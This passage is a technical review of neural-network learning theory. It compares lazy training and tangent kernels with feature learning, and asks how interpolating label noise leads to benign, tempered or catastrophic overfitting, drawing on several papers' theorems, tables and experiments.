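In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) compared lazy training with feature learning. They first considered a one-hidden-layer ReLU network learning a random smooth function on a sphere. In the lazy limit, training the network is equivalent to ridgeless regression with the tangent kernel. To represent feature learning, they took the interpolating network with the smallest total output weight, which needs at most n distinct neurons for n training points. Gradient descent from very small weights reached a different solution that was also sparse, with a number of distinct neurons proportional to n.

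For a smooth enough target, the test error falls as a power of n. The predicted powers, for inputs with d coordinates, are:

| Input dimension d | Lazy training | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−4) | n^(−4) |
| 3 | n^(−3) | n^(−2.5) |
| 5 | n^(−2.5) | n^(−1.75) |

Experiments with a constant target matched these exponents, except in two dimensions at large n, where the feature-learning network had not finished training. In five dimensions, ten times as much data divides the error by about 316 with lazy training and by about 56 with feature learning. As d grows, the exponents approach 2 for lazy training and 1 for feature learning. If the target is rough, its roughness limits both methods, and their errors fall at the same rate.

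The difference comes from the shape of the functions that each predictor sums. The tangent-kernel predictor is a sum of n bumps, each sharp only at its training input and at the opposite point of the sphere. A ReLU neuron has a crease that runs all the way around the sphere. A sum of n creased functions is less smooth than a sum of n bumps, so it differs more from a smooth target between the training points. On a circle, a crease is only two points, so the two methods do equally well.

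Petrini and colleagues then trained fully connected networks on up to about 10,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. Lazy training gave lower test error than feature learning on all three. They attributed this to the feature-learning networks being more sensitive to small smooth deformations, such as a slight stretch, that change an image's pixels but not its class. Sensitivity here means how much the output changes under a deformation, relative to a random change of the same size. Feature learning did make the output less sensitive to noise in the border pixels, but this benefit did not make up for the loss of smoothness.

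Many convolutional networks, by contrast, do better when they learn features. Lee (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found that kernel methods outperformed fully connected networks of finite width but did worse than convolutional ones. For a convolutional network on MNIST, Geiger and colleagues reported that the error fell like n^(−1/2) with feature learning and like n^(−1/3) with lazy training. Petrini and colleagues regard the success of feature learning in modern architectures as unexplained. They doubt that convolution and pooling explain it by making networks insensitive to deformations from the start, so that sparse features no longer do harm, because the best architectures often lack pooling and become insensitive only during training.

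The regression tasks in this work have no label noise. "Overfitting" in the title refers to features that follow the positions of the training inputs too closely, which increases the bias even when the labels are perfect. The results show that learned features can make a predictor rougher, but they don't measure how much this increases the error caused by wrong labels.

### Least-norm networks in one dimension

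The effect of creases on noisy labels is clearest when the input is a single number. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, analysed the one-hidden-layer ReLU network, of any width, that fits all its labels with the smallest sum of squared weights. The network can also include a straight-line term that does not count towards the sum. No kernel gives this solution, so it represents the feature-learning regime.

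The fitted function consists of straight pieces with at most one bend between neighbouring training points. It resembles the result of joining the points with straight lines, which is a tempered method, except where those lines bend the same way at two points in a row. There the network fits the data with smaller weights by extending the lines on either side of that pair until they meet, which makes a spike above or below the data.

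A tall spike needs a steep line on each side, and a line is steep when two training inputs with different labels lie very close together. The chance that a line rises by more than h over a typical gap is about σ/h for large h, so the chance of a spike taller than h is about (σ/h)². If error is the average of |f̂(x) − y|^p, where p is now the power, the spikes contribute a finite amount when p is below 2 and an infinite amount at p = 2.

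Joshi and colleagues proved the corresponding result. For 1 ≤ p < 2, overfitting is tempered, and the test error is at most of order 1/(2 − p) times that of the true function. For squared error (p = 2), overfitting is catastrophic, but by the rough count above, the error would grow slowly, like σ² log n.

Whether overfitting is tempered also depends on whether the error is averaged over training sets or measured on a typical one, and on how the inputs are spaced. At either end of the data, the network extends its outermost line with no second line to limit it, so one steep line is enough to cause a large error. The average over training sets is therefore infinite even for absolute error, although overfitting is tempered for a typical training set. If the inputs lie on an evenly spaced grid, no two of them are very close, and overfitting is tempered for every p.

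With random inputs and a smooth true function, the Laplace kernel's excess risk levels off at two thirds of σ², while this network's squared error diverges. This is the clearest known case of a feature-learning solution handling noise worse than a kernel does. But theorists do not know which interpolating solution gradient descent favours in regression, although earlier experiments found similar spikes in networks trained with it. Tall spikes also matter much less in classification, and Joshi and colleagues cite a concurrent proof that overfitting is tempered there.

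### Networks that stop before they interpolate

Many arguments on both sides assume that the network fits its noisy labels. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that it may not, even when it has more than enough neurons to do so. They considered a linear target, f*(x) = β*·x, with noisy labels and training that starts from very small weights. The vector β* is unrelated to the filter exponent above.

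At first the network's output is almost zero, and each neuron with weights w feels the pull

$$D(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i:\,w\cdot x_i>0} y_i\,x_i .$$

Neurons with tiny weights change direction much faster than they grow, so they turn to stable directions before the network has fitted anything. With few examples, D(w) depends heavily on which examples activate the neuron, and there can be many stable directions. With many examples, D(w) is close to its average. If the inputs are symmetric around zero and vary roughly equally in every direction, this average is about β*/2 for every w, which leaves only two stable directions, β* and −β*.

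After this phase, a network of any width behaves like two neurons, which cannot fit thousands of noisy labels. Boursier and Flammarion proved that, once n exceeds a constant times d³ log d, training ends at the least-squares fit on each half of the data. The excess risk is then of order d/n, which tends to zero as n grows with d fixed. Early stopping is unnecessary because the network never enters a phase of fitting the noise.

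They also trained networks of 10,000 neurons on five-dimensional Gaussian inputs, without the theorem's assumptions about inputs and initial weights. With up to about 3,000 training examples, the networks interpolated and overfitting was tempered. With more, they stopped interpolating and their test error came close to σ². With 500 examples, 69% of the neurons pointed clearly away from the least-squares direction. With 5,000, 91% were closely aligned with it or its opposite. A more complex target, a smoother activation function and the Adam optimizer gave similar results.

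This weakens the case that learned features make fitting noise more harmful in fixed dimension. The least-norm interpolator may be catastrophic there, but a network that starts from small weights may never reach it. A sufficiently wide lazy network would keep interpolating at every sample size, and would keep the extra test error from tempered overfitting. Removing spare directions is therefore harmful while enough of them remain to fit the noise, and helpful once too few remain.

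The result also complicates the case that fitting noise is harmless, because a network that predicts well after training on noisy labels may not have fit the noise. Test error alone cannot show whether it did, so an experimenter has to check whether the training error is near zero or near σ².

It is uncertain how widely this escape applies. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, d³ log d is about 230 billion examples, although Boursier and Flammarion point to image-generating models that stop memorising at much smaller sample sizes. They also note that interpolation is common in classification but much harder to reach in regression. Zhang and colleagues showed that image classifiers can fit even random labels, and the small-filter networks of Aerni and colleagues fitted all their flipped labels when training continued. The trade-off between strong assumptions and harmless fitting of noise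 still applies to classifiers like these.

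## How well a kernel stands in for the trained network

If a trained network is a kernel method, regression with its kernel should make about as many mistakes on test data as the network does. The strong version of this claim uses the tangent kernel at initialisation, and the weak version uses a kernel taken from the network during or after training. Researchers can test either version on ordinary labels before adding noise. If the error rates differ, the network has learned something the kernel lacks, and there is less reason to trust the kernel's predictions about noise. Similar error rates on ordinary labels would still not prove that label noise harms both models equally.

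### The kernel at initialisation

In 2020, Lee compared networks of ordinary width with the tangent kernels of their infinite-width limits on CIFAR-10. The basic networks trained on squared error with a small learning rate and no regularisation, conditions that should favour the correspondence. The comparison also included the average output of 64 networks that differed only in their random initial weights. The test accuracies were:

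| Architecture | One network | Average of 64 networks | Infinite-width kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46% | 58% | 58% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 61% | 71% | 67% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 81% | 85% | 77% |

The flattened network passes the features at every image position to its output layer, while the pooled network first averages them over positions.

The strong claim holds up well for fully connected networks. A single network trails the kernel by 12 percentage points, but averaging the predictions of networks trained from different initial weights closes the gap, so it comes from variance. For pooled convolutional networks, the kernel does worse than even a single network. The comparison also favors the kernels, because Lee tuned a ridge penalty for each of them, while the basic networks trained until they fitted their data.

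Common training practices weaken the correspondence further. Weight decay and early stopping raised the flattened network from 61% to 76%, well above its kernel. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas a ridge penalty on the tangent kernel pulls them towards their initial values, so the two penalties favour different solutions.

Lee also found that a linearised pooled network trains extremely slowly. After more than 10 million steps it had fitted less than 90% of its training images and classified about 70% of test images correctly, while the infinite-width kernel reached 77%. Training was slow because the kernel was badly conditioned, as with the linearised network of Chizat and colleagues.

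Geiger and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping training only when the network had classified every training image correctly by a set margin, so their lazy and feature-learning networks both fitted their data. With 10,000 training images, fully connected networks did better with lazy training than with feature learning on images of clothing, digits and handwritten letters, and on CIFAR-10. Increasing the number of hidden layers from three to nine did not change this on the clothing images. The exception was a set of digits reduced to their ten directions of greatest variance, where feature learning did slightly better. On the clothing images, a convolutional network did best in a narrow range of output scales between the two regimes.

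In both regimes, the error of an average over many networks hardly depended on width, so the regimes differ in more than how much randomness remains from initialisation.

### How fast the error falls with more data

Comparing two models at one sample size n can be misleading, because the model with the lower test error may be different at a larger n. Many learning curves follow a power law, with test error proportional to n^(−β), so a larger β means that the error falls faster as n grows. For the convolutional network on MNIST mentioned earlier, β was about 1/3 with lazy training and 1/2 with feature learning. Ten times as much data would therefore divide the error by about 2.2 with lazy training and 3.2 with feature learning.

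A simple model gives the same two numbers. Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020), in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, considered classification in d dimensions when the label depends on only k of them. During feature learning, the first layer becomes nearly insensitive to the other d − k directions, much as if someone had squeezed the data along them. By scaling arguments, Paccolat and colleagues obtained

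$$\beta_{\text{lazy}} = \frac{d}{3d-2}, \qquad \beta_{\text{feature}} = \frac{d+\tfrac12(d-k)}{3d-2}\quad (k>1).$$

If d is large and k stays fixed, the kernel and feature-learning exponents tend to 1/3 and 1/2. With a single relevant direction, the feature-learning exponent is instead (2d − 1)/(3d − 2), which tends to 2/3. The agreement with MNIST could be a coincidence, since the model describes a one-hidden-layer network and the MNIST network was convolutional. Still, the model suggests how features that ignore irrelevant directions could change the exponent itself.

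Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, made the most careful comparison of learning curves. They trained a small convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. They gave the network and its kernels the same optimiser settings and scaled the weights so that all of them would agree at infinite width. Any difference is therefore an effect of finite width. The fitted exponents were:

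| Model | β | Error divided by, for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel of the finite network, at initialisation | 0.185 | 1.5 |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 0.213 | 1.6 |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 2.0 |

The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues made it four times narrower or 16 times wider, and when they changed the learning rate, dropped momentum or used full-batch gradient descent. These runs stopped at their lowest test error. When training continued to convergence, the exponents were 0.292 for the network and 0.219 for the infinite-width kernel, so early stopping does not explain the gap.

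The ratio of errors between the network and the infinite-width kernel grows like n^0.094, where n is the sample size. This is a factor of about 1.5 for a hundredfold increase in data. Because the difference grows so slowly, the kernel can look like a good approximation at a single sample size.

The effect of width confirms the limit theorem, but practical networks are far from the limit. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. On a house-number task with only 1,000 images, Vyas and colleagues could use widths up to 4,096, and the deterioration was stronger. The theorem applies when the width is much larger than the number of examples, and ordinary networks are trained on far more examples than they have neurons per layer.

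### When the gap should appear

These results leave open why the initial kernel does nearly as well as the network on some tasks and much worse on others. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, proposed that the gap depends on whether the input distribution reveals which directions determine the target.

In their model, the target depends on d₀ of the d input directions, with d₀ much smaller than d. The inputs have variance r² in each of these relevant directions and variance one in each of the others. They studied kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs, a family that includes the tangent kernels of fully connected networks. For these kernels, the dimension that counts is not d but

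$$d_{\text{eff}} = \max\left(d_0,\ \frac{d}{r^2}\right).$$

When n lies between d_eff^ℓ and d_eff^(ℓ+1), kernel ridge regression learns the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree at most ℓ, and little more. The quantity d/r² appears because a relevant direction has a kernel eigenvalue of roughly r²/d. Higher-degree parts of the kernel act like a ridge penalty of constant size, so the regression recovers that direction only when n times this eigenvalue exceeds about one.

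If the inputs have d = 1,000 dimensions, the target might depend on only d₀ = 10 directions. When all directions have equal variance, d_eff is 1,000, and a kernel needs on the order of a million examples to learn a quadratic target. When the relevant directions have a variance of 100, d_eff falls to 10 and about a hundred examples are enough, ignoring constants. A network can find the relevant directions from the labels, so it relies much less on their variance being large. The single-index model is an extreme case, in which the inputs alone carry no information about the relevant direction.

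Ghorbani and colleagues tested the idea on the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST. They suspected that the broad, low-frequency shapes in these images both determine the class and account for most of the variance. If so, adding random noise to the fine, high-frequency detail should remove the kernels' advantage. On the original images, a two-layer network, its tangent kernel and even a quadratic polynomial had similar accuracy. As noise was added to the training and test images, with the labels unchanged, the kernels' accuracy fell rapidly, while the network's fell less and ended up well above theirs.

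The researchers describe their model as highly stylised, because the structure of real images is not a fixed set of linear directions. But the model makes a specific prediction, and the experiment changed the one property that matters in the theory. The experiment also suggests that the good results of kernels on clean image sets may not carry over to tasks whose inputs are less helpful.

### The kernel after training

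Geiger and colleagues trained a Wide Residual Network on two groups of CIFAR-10 images, computed its tangent kernel after training, and then trained a new predictor with that kernel fixed. The predictor's test error was essentially the same as the network's, while the kernel from initialisation did worse. The final kernel seemed to capture everything useful that the network had learned.

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested when the kernel acquires this information. They trained a residual network normally for some number of epochs (passes through the training data), replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and trained the approximation further. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), after three or four epochs of normal training, the approximation's error was a third or less of the initial kernel's. After 30 to 90 epochs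 of normal training, the approximation matched a network trained normally for all 200. The kernel changed quickly in the first two or three epochs and then at a slow, steady rate.

Two features of the design favor the kernel. The linear approximation starts from the network's current outputs, so it begins with the accuracy the network has already reached, and Fort and colleagues stopped training it when its test error was lowest. Vyas and colleagues instead fitted a new predictor using only the extracted kernel, without the network's outputs. When they took the kernel from a network trained on n images and refitted it to the same n images, its learning curve was still very close to the network's.

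Refitting to n fresh images gave nearly the same curve. This bears on the objection that a learned kernel already depends on the labels it must fit. Reusing those labels made little difference to the test error, at least in this case, where they had no added noise.

The match depends on learning the kernel from more data as n grows. When Vyas and colleagues froze a kernel learned from 16,000 images and varied only the number of images in the refit, the error fell like n^(−0.103). With a kernel learned from 64,000 images, it fell like n^(−0.097). Both rates are slower than that of the kernel at initialisation. The kernel learned from 64,000 images had lower error than the one learned from 16,000, and in a separate test with 500 images in the refit, the error kept falling as the number of images used to learn the kernel increased to about a million. A learned kernel probably does well with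 few refit images because it already contains information from the many images used to learn it, so additional refit images improve it less.

This makes the weak claim harder to use. The labels benign, tempered and catastrophic describe how one kernel behaves as n goes to infinity, but a network that learns features has a different kernel at every n. The formula (b − 1)σ² may still describe the error that noise adds at a given sample size. Predicting what happens as the data grow also requires knowing how b changes with n, which the accuracy experiments do not show.

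Vyas and colleagues also disputed the idea that the kernel stops improving after a few epochs. They extracted kernels throughout training on 64,000 images and fitted each to the whole training set. The kernels' test error barely improved for the first half epoch. It then fell along a nearly straight line on a log-log plot against training time until epoch 32, when the network had fitted more than 95% of its training images.

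The two groups' measurements are compatible. A straight line on logarithmic axes means that each doubling of the training time cuts the error by the same fraction. On an ordinary time axis, the same curve drops steeply and then flattens. The groups disagree mostly about whether the later, slower improvement matters. It does matter when the data are noisy, because a learned kernel is nearly independent of individual labels only if its features stop changing early. The plot ends before the network has fitted the last few percent of its examples, so it does not show how the kernel behaves while the network fits the hardest ones.

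### Predicting the error of a real network's kernel

In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether kernel theory works on real kernels. They computed the tangent kernels of residual networks with up to 101 layers, some with random weights and others trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then ran kernel ridge regression with these kernels on five image data sets and tried to predict its test error from the training data alone.

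Their formula is an old one from statistics, generalised cross-validation. If k₁, …, k_n are the eigenvalues of the similarity table K_n, it estimates the test error as

$$\widehat{R} = \left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+k_i}\right)^{-2}\cdot\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\hat f(x_i)\big)^2 .$$

The last factor is the training error. Ridge regression shrinks the error along the i-th eigenvector of K_n by the factor λ/(λ + k_i), so the training error underestimates the test error. The formula corrects for this by dividing by the square of the average shrinkage. As the ridge λ goes to zero, the training error and the squared shrinkage both go to zero, but their ratio stays finite. Unlike the test-error formula of Simon and colleagues, this one doesn't require the true eigenvalues or the target, which nobody knows for photographs.

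More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the measured squared error, in both absolute and relative terms. Across sample sizes and ridge strengths, the correlation between predicted and measured error was at least 0.979 on every data set. A rival estimate that used only the eigenvalues had a correlation of 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST, and the correlation for one based on the size of the solution had the wrong sign everywhere.

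What the formula predicts is the squared error of ridge regression with a given, constant kernel. It does not predict the error of the network from which the kernel came. When Wei and colleagues trained the whole pretrained network further on the new task, which they call finetuning, its classification error was always lower than the kernel's:

| Data set | Finetuned network | Tangent kernel | Last layer only |
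|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.9% | 19.0% | 33.9% |
| Flowers-102 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Food-101 | 15.3% | 21.3% | 33.7% |

The formula also cannot be used to predict which kernel training will produce, because the network must be trained before the kernel can be computed. The evidence for the formula under exact interpolation is empirical, since the proof assumes a positive ridge λ. The error bound grows like 1/λ as the ridge shrinks, and the formula's predictions were also less accurate in experiments with small ridges.

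The formula also does not separate the error caused by label noise from the error caused by missing part of the target. Wei and colleagues showed that this is unavoidable in high dimensions. They add to each input one extra coordinate that is proportional to its label noise and has a tiny variance. The noisy labels then become an exact function of the inputs, with an enormous weight on that coordinate. As the coordinate's variance goes to zero, ridge regression on the extended inputs gives the same predictions as on the original ones. A noisy regression problem is therefore indistinguishable from a noiseless one with a complicated target, so experimenters can measure the effect of noise only if they add a known amount themselves.

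The kernels do allow an estimate of how pretraining changes the exponent b. For kernels from random and pretrained networks, the table gives b and the rate at which the squared error of the best ridge regression fell as n grew.

| Data set and network | b, random | b, pretrained | Error exponent, random | Error exponent, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 18 layers | 1.66 | 1.35 | 0.166 | 0.188 |
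| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 1.54 | 1.27 | 0.059 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, 34 layers | 1.48 | 1.26 | 0.014 | 0.124 |

The eigenvalues of the pretrained kernels here decay more slowly than those of the random ones, although many people expect learned features to produce a few large eigenvalues and a tail that vanishes quickly. The pretrained kernels predict better because more of the target lies in the directions with large eigenvalues.

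If the formula (b − 1)σ² holds for these kernels, interpolating label noise on CIFAR-100 would add about 0.26σ² to the test error with the pretrained kernel and 0.48σ² with the random one. That would support the view that learned features make fitting noise less harmful. The pretraining used other images and other labels, so the kernel is fixed before the fit and the formula could in principle apply. For the same reason, the estimate gives little information about a network that learns its features from the noisy labels.

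### How much the features change and whether they improve

Many of these experiments measure feature learning by how much the tangent kernel changes. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) argue that this measures the strength of feature learning, not the quality of the features. They define strength as one minus the similarity between the tangent kernels before and after training, and quality as the test error of the infinite-width tangent kernel minus the test error of the network.

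To separate the two, they trained networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. A network cannot generalise from shuffled labels, so a measure of useful feature learning should differ between the two cases. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the strength was about the same with both.

Göring and colleagues also used staircase functions, sums of products in which each new term adds one more input coordinate, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. With more than about 1,000 examples, fully connected networks learn these with errors orders of magnitude below those of their tangent kernels. From about 3,000 examples onwards, the kernel changed more with true labels than with shuffled ones, so the measure seemed to work. But when the researchers changed the output scale by a factor of 100, this difference disappeared and the test error barely moved. Measures based on the network's last layer also did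 not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones.

The CIFAR-10 result is the weaker of the two, because the residual network trained on those images did about as well as its kernel up to roughly 10,000 examples, leaving little advantage for any measure to detect. In the staircase result, the network far outperformed its kernel, yet the measure still depended on an arbitrary scale. That result also fits the earlier point that weights generally have to move further to fit noise than to fit a clean target, so a network can change its kernel a great deal while memorising.

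A network can also predict well with little change to its kernel if the initial kernel already suits the task, as the lazily trained image classifiers of Petrini and colleagues did. So if lowering the output scale s makes the kernel change more, that alone does not show that the features improved. Fitting the learned kernel to fresh data, as Vyas and colleagues did, tests directly whether they did.

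## Whether trained networks overfit as kernels do

Researchers can directly test how much label noise harms a network by adding wrong labels, training the network until it fits them, and measuring how the harm changes as the sample size n grows. Mallinar and colleagues ran this test on several kinds of network, alongside their theory of how different kernels overfit. In the classification experiments, they gave wrong labels to a randomly chosen share p of the training examples, then measured the clean error, which is the share of new, correctly labeled inputs that the network misclassifies.

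### Four experiments with wrong labels

In one experiment, Wide Residual Networks sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles after fitting training labels with a noise rate p between 0 and 50%. Their clean error rose with p, whereas a benign method's would stay near zero, and the error curves approached a limit above zero as n grew. The same happened with all ten classes, and with an older type of convolutional network on CINIC-10, a similar collection of photographs. These results fit the kernel prediction that the harm levels off at a constant. The limit is an extrapolation, though, because the two-class data set has only 40,000 training images.

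In another experiment, Mallinar and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on up to 360,000 examples whose correct label was always +1. The inputs lay on a sphere in ten dimensions, and each run stopped at the same very small training error. Even at the largest sample sizes, a slight amount of label noise kept the network from learning the constant. This is consistent with the kernel prediction that the harm from fitting noise does not depend on the target, but the experiment did not compare the constant with a more complicated target on the same inputs.

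To test early stopping, they trained Wide Residual Networks to tell zeros from ones in the SVHN photographs of house numbers. When they stopped each run at the epoch that did best on held-out data, the clean error approached zero as n grew, even when a sizeable share of the labels were wrong. When they trained to interpolation, the noise profiles converged to a roughly straight line. Kernel regression should behave the first way with a ridge and the second way without one. However, on handwritten digits they saw the same contrast between taking a vote among the k nearest training examples, with k growing slowly with n, and copying the label of the single nearest one. Many methods improve when they average over the noise, so the networks' agreement with kernel regression is only weak support for the kernel account.

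The kernel formula applies most directly to the regression experiment. The inputs lay on a four-dimensional sphere, and each label was 1 plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, so the Bayes risk was 1. A ReLU network with four layers of about 500 neurons was trained on these labels by full-batch gradient descent. At first the training and test errors fell together, and the test error came close to 1. Then the training error dropped below 1, which requires fitting noise, and the test error began to rise. It ended above 1, at a level that was about the same as the sample size n grew.

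Kernel theory predicts this time course. The formula for the ReLU tangent kernel gives an excess risk of σ²/d, so the test error should end near 1.25. Copying the label of the nearest training example would instead give a test error of 2. Mallinar and colleagues say only that the final error is finite and above the Bayes risk, which is consistent with both numbers.

### Noise profiles of slope one

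Mallinar and colleagues point out that their classification results differ from the kernel formula in one respect. At large n, the profiles all seem to approach a straight line of slope one, so 10% wrong training labels lead to about 10% wrong answers on new inputs. In kernel regression the harm is also proportional to the noise, but the constant b − 1 is generally smaller than one. They suggest that this is an important difference between classification and regression, but do not explain the slope.

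The mismatch is not just a matter of units, as a short calculation shows. Give the two classes the labels +1 and −1. Where the correct label is +1, the average training label is 1 − 2p and the noise variance is 4p(1 − p). On a d-dimensional sphere, ridgeless regression with the ReLU tangent kernel then predicts 1 − 2p plus an error of variance about 4p(1 − p)/d. The sign is wrong only where this error is below −(1 − 2p). By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, that happens for at most a share

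$$\frac{4p(1-p)/d}{4p(1-p)/d+(1-2p)^2}$$

of new inputs, which is about 4p/d when p is small. In more than four dimensions, the kernel's profile must therefore start out below the line of slope one.

The sphere in the ten-dimensional experiment has d = 9. With 10% of the labels flipped, the bound on the clean error is about 6%, and the clean error would be only about 0.003% if the errors followed a bell curve. A slope-one profile there is hard to reconcile with the formula for the network's initial kernel, unless the formula greatly underestimates the variance. It may, because the variance in Barzilai and Shamir's experiment on a disk seemed to keep growing with n.

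A slope of one had already appeared in Nakkiran and Bansal's *Distributional Generalization* (2020). They labelled CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects and relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made 3% of all training labels wrong. Although the labels did not identify which animals were cats, a Wide Residual Network that fitted them classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, while its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected.

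In a related experiment on the ten original classes, they relabelled a share p of one class as another and varied p from 0 to 1. The share of new images from that class that the network mislabelled stayed close to p. The best possible classifier would choose the more frequent label, so its answers would switch abruptly at p = 0.5. The network behaved as if it drew each answer at random, with the frequencies of the training labels.

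Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that interpolating classifiers reproduce the rate of wrong training labels on test inputs, within any group of inputs that the same kind of model could learn to recognise from n examples. When only cats had wrong labels, a fully connected network, which cannot reliably tell cats from dogs, also made errors on other classes. So did a residual network that stopped training early, because it had not fitted the wrong labels.

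They found the same pattern in decision trees and in a Gaussian kernel on handwritten digits, so slope one is not unique to networks. But it conflicts with the small harm that the formula gives for the ReLU tangent kernel in many dimensions.

### Why a tempered result does not identify a kernel

Nakkiran and Bansal proved their conjecture for the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. As n grows, that example gets closer to the new input, but its label is still wrong with probability p, so the clean error tends to p. In regression, the rule copies all the noise in one label, so its excess risk tends to σ² in any dimension.

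Joining points on a line gives the same slope. Between two correctly labelled neighbours, the predicted sign is right everywhere, and between two flipped ones it is wrong everywhere. Between a correct and a flipped neighbour, the line crosses zero halfway, so the sign is wrong on half the gap. The total clean error is

$$p^2+\tfrac12\cdot 2p(1-p)=p .$$

The following comparison uses only limits for large n and smooth targets, with the tangent-kernel row taken from the formula.

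| Interpolating method | Excess risk in regression | Clean error with a share p of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1-nearest neighbour | σ² in any dimension | p |
| Straight lines, one dimension | two thirds of σ² | p |
| ReLU tangent kernel, d-dimensional sphere | about σ²/d | at most about 4p/d for small p |

The tempered class is broad enough to include nearest-neighbour rules, which have no weights, training or eigenvalues, and even methods too simple to represent the target.

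Even in a simple method, the type of overfitting can depend on a single parameter. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies singular kernel smoothing, with weights proportional to the inverse of distance raised to the power β. Overfitting is benign when β equals the dimension d. With a larger β, nearby points get too much weight, and the clean error stays between a power of p and roughly p. With a smaller β, there are targets for which the error stays above a constant however small p is.

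The finding that interpolating networks are tempered does not show that they work as kernels do. A better test is whether the harm from overfitting varies with the dimension and the target as kernel theory predicts. Mallinar and colleagues did not vary either one separately in their network experiments, and they list the effect of dimension as an open question.

### From one dimension to many

*From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) studies the task with the constant label in different dimensions. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each with a bias, a trainable constant added to its input, and it trains on the logistic loss. Earlier theorems show that once such a network classifies all its training data correctly, gradient descent in infinitesimal steps pushes its weights towards a stationary point of the problem of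 finding the smallest weights that give every training example an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. The new theorems describe these stationary points, so they do not assume lazy training.

For inputs spread evenly over an interval, overfitting is tempered. At large n, the clean error of any stationary point lies between constant multiples of p⁵ and √p. The lower bound comes from runs of five neighbouring points with flipped labels, which occur with frequency about p⁵. Somewhere in each run, the network must have the wrong sign across a whole gap between points. If the stationary point is also a local minimum, the clean error is proportional to p, because next to an isolated flipped point the network then runs in a straight line from −1 to +1 and crosses zero halfway, as in the calculation for straight-line interpolation. Neither result depends on the network's width.

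Overfitting is benign in high dimension. If d is at least of order n², up to logarithmic factors, p is below some constant, and the weights are not much larger than the smallest possible, then the clean error tends to zero exponentially fast in d.

The proof compares two ways of fitting the data. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, a network that doesn't use its biases would need separate weights for each of the (1 − p)n correctly labelled points, and the sum of squared weights would grow in proportion to their number. If the biases add up to a positive constant output, only the pn flipped points need separate weights. For small p, this makes the sum of squared weights much smaller, and the constant output determines the predicted label of almost every new input.

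This explanation depends on the biases. Any network with two neurons and no biases that fits a training set with at least one flipped label has a clean error of at least one half. Wider networks without biases can also fail, because when the inputs are exactly orthogonal, some stationary points have a clean error close to one half at any width the proof allows. Removing the biases can therefore change the class of overfitting even for the simplest target.

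Kornowski and colleagues also trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 500 and 2,000 examples. As the dimension rose, the noise profile changed gradually from nearly a straight line to nearly flat. Almost benign behaviour began well below the dimension of order n² that the theorem requires. But when p was close to one half, the clean error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimension they tried. Kernel theory also predicts less harm in higher dimensions, but these are classification errors, so the comparison is again between classes. The theorems cover only a constant target, and they don't cover any fixed dimension above one.

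### The smallest and the most typical networks

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, proved results for deep networks in that gap without using kernels or gradient descent. Their inputs are strings of d bits, and their neurons output 0 or 1 and have weights of 0 or 1. A fixed network produces the correct labels, and each label then flips independently with probability p. They study two interpolating networks, the one with the fewest weights and one drawn at random from all weight settings that fit the data.

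For large n, both choices give an error of about 2p(1 − p) on noisy test labels. If the clean error is c, a noisy test label disagrees with the network with probability c(1 − p) + p(1 − c), which equals 2p(1 − p) when c = p. So both choices have a noise profile of slope one. With 10% of labels flipped, they get about 18% of noisy test labels wrong, while the best predictor gets 10% wrong.

A rough count suggests why the slope should be one. Write the network as the correct rule plus a second function that marks which labels to flip. If that function marks a share q of all inputs, and its marks are otherwise random, it agrees with all n training labels with probability

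$$q^{pn}(1-q)^{(1-p)n}.$$

This probability is largest at q = p, where it equals 2^(−nH(p)). Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the noise. Nearly all the functions that fit the flipped labels therefore also mark a share p of the new inputs, although none of those inputs have flipped labels.

The proof constructs a network that memorises the flips with about nH(p) one-bit weights, close to the minimum number of bits needed to encode them. If the chance of a flip may depend on the input, the argument gives only an upper bound on the error measured against noisy test labels. That bound is 1 − 2^(−H(p)), or about 28% at p = 10%.

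The theorems require at least 16 layers. They also require more than about d² examples but far fewer than 2^(d/2), so that inputs seldom repeat. A randomly drawn network may have many more weights than examples, but it must have far fewer neurons than examples for the bound to be useful. Within these limits, slope one does not require a particular training algorithm, because it results from choosing at random among all the networks that fit, given this way of counting them.

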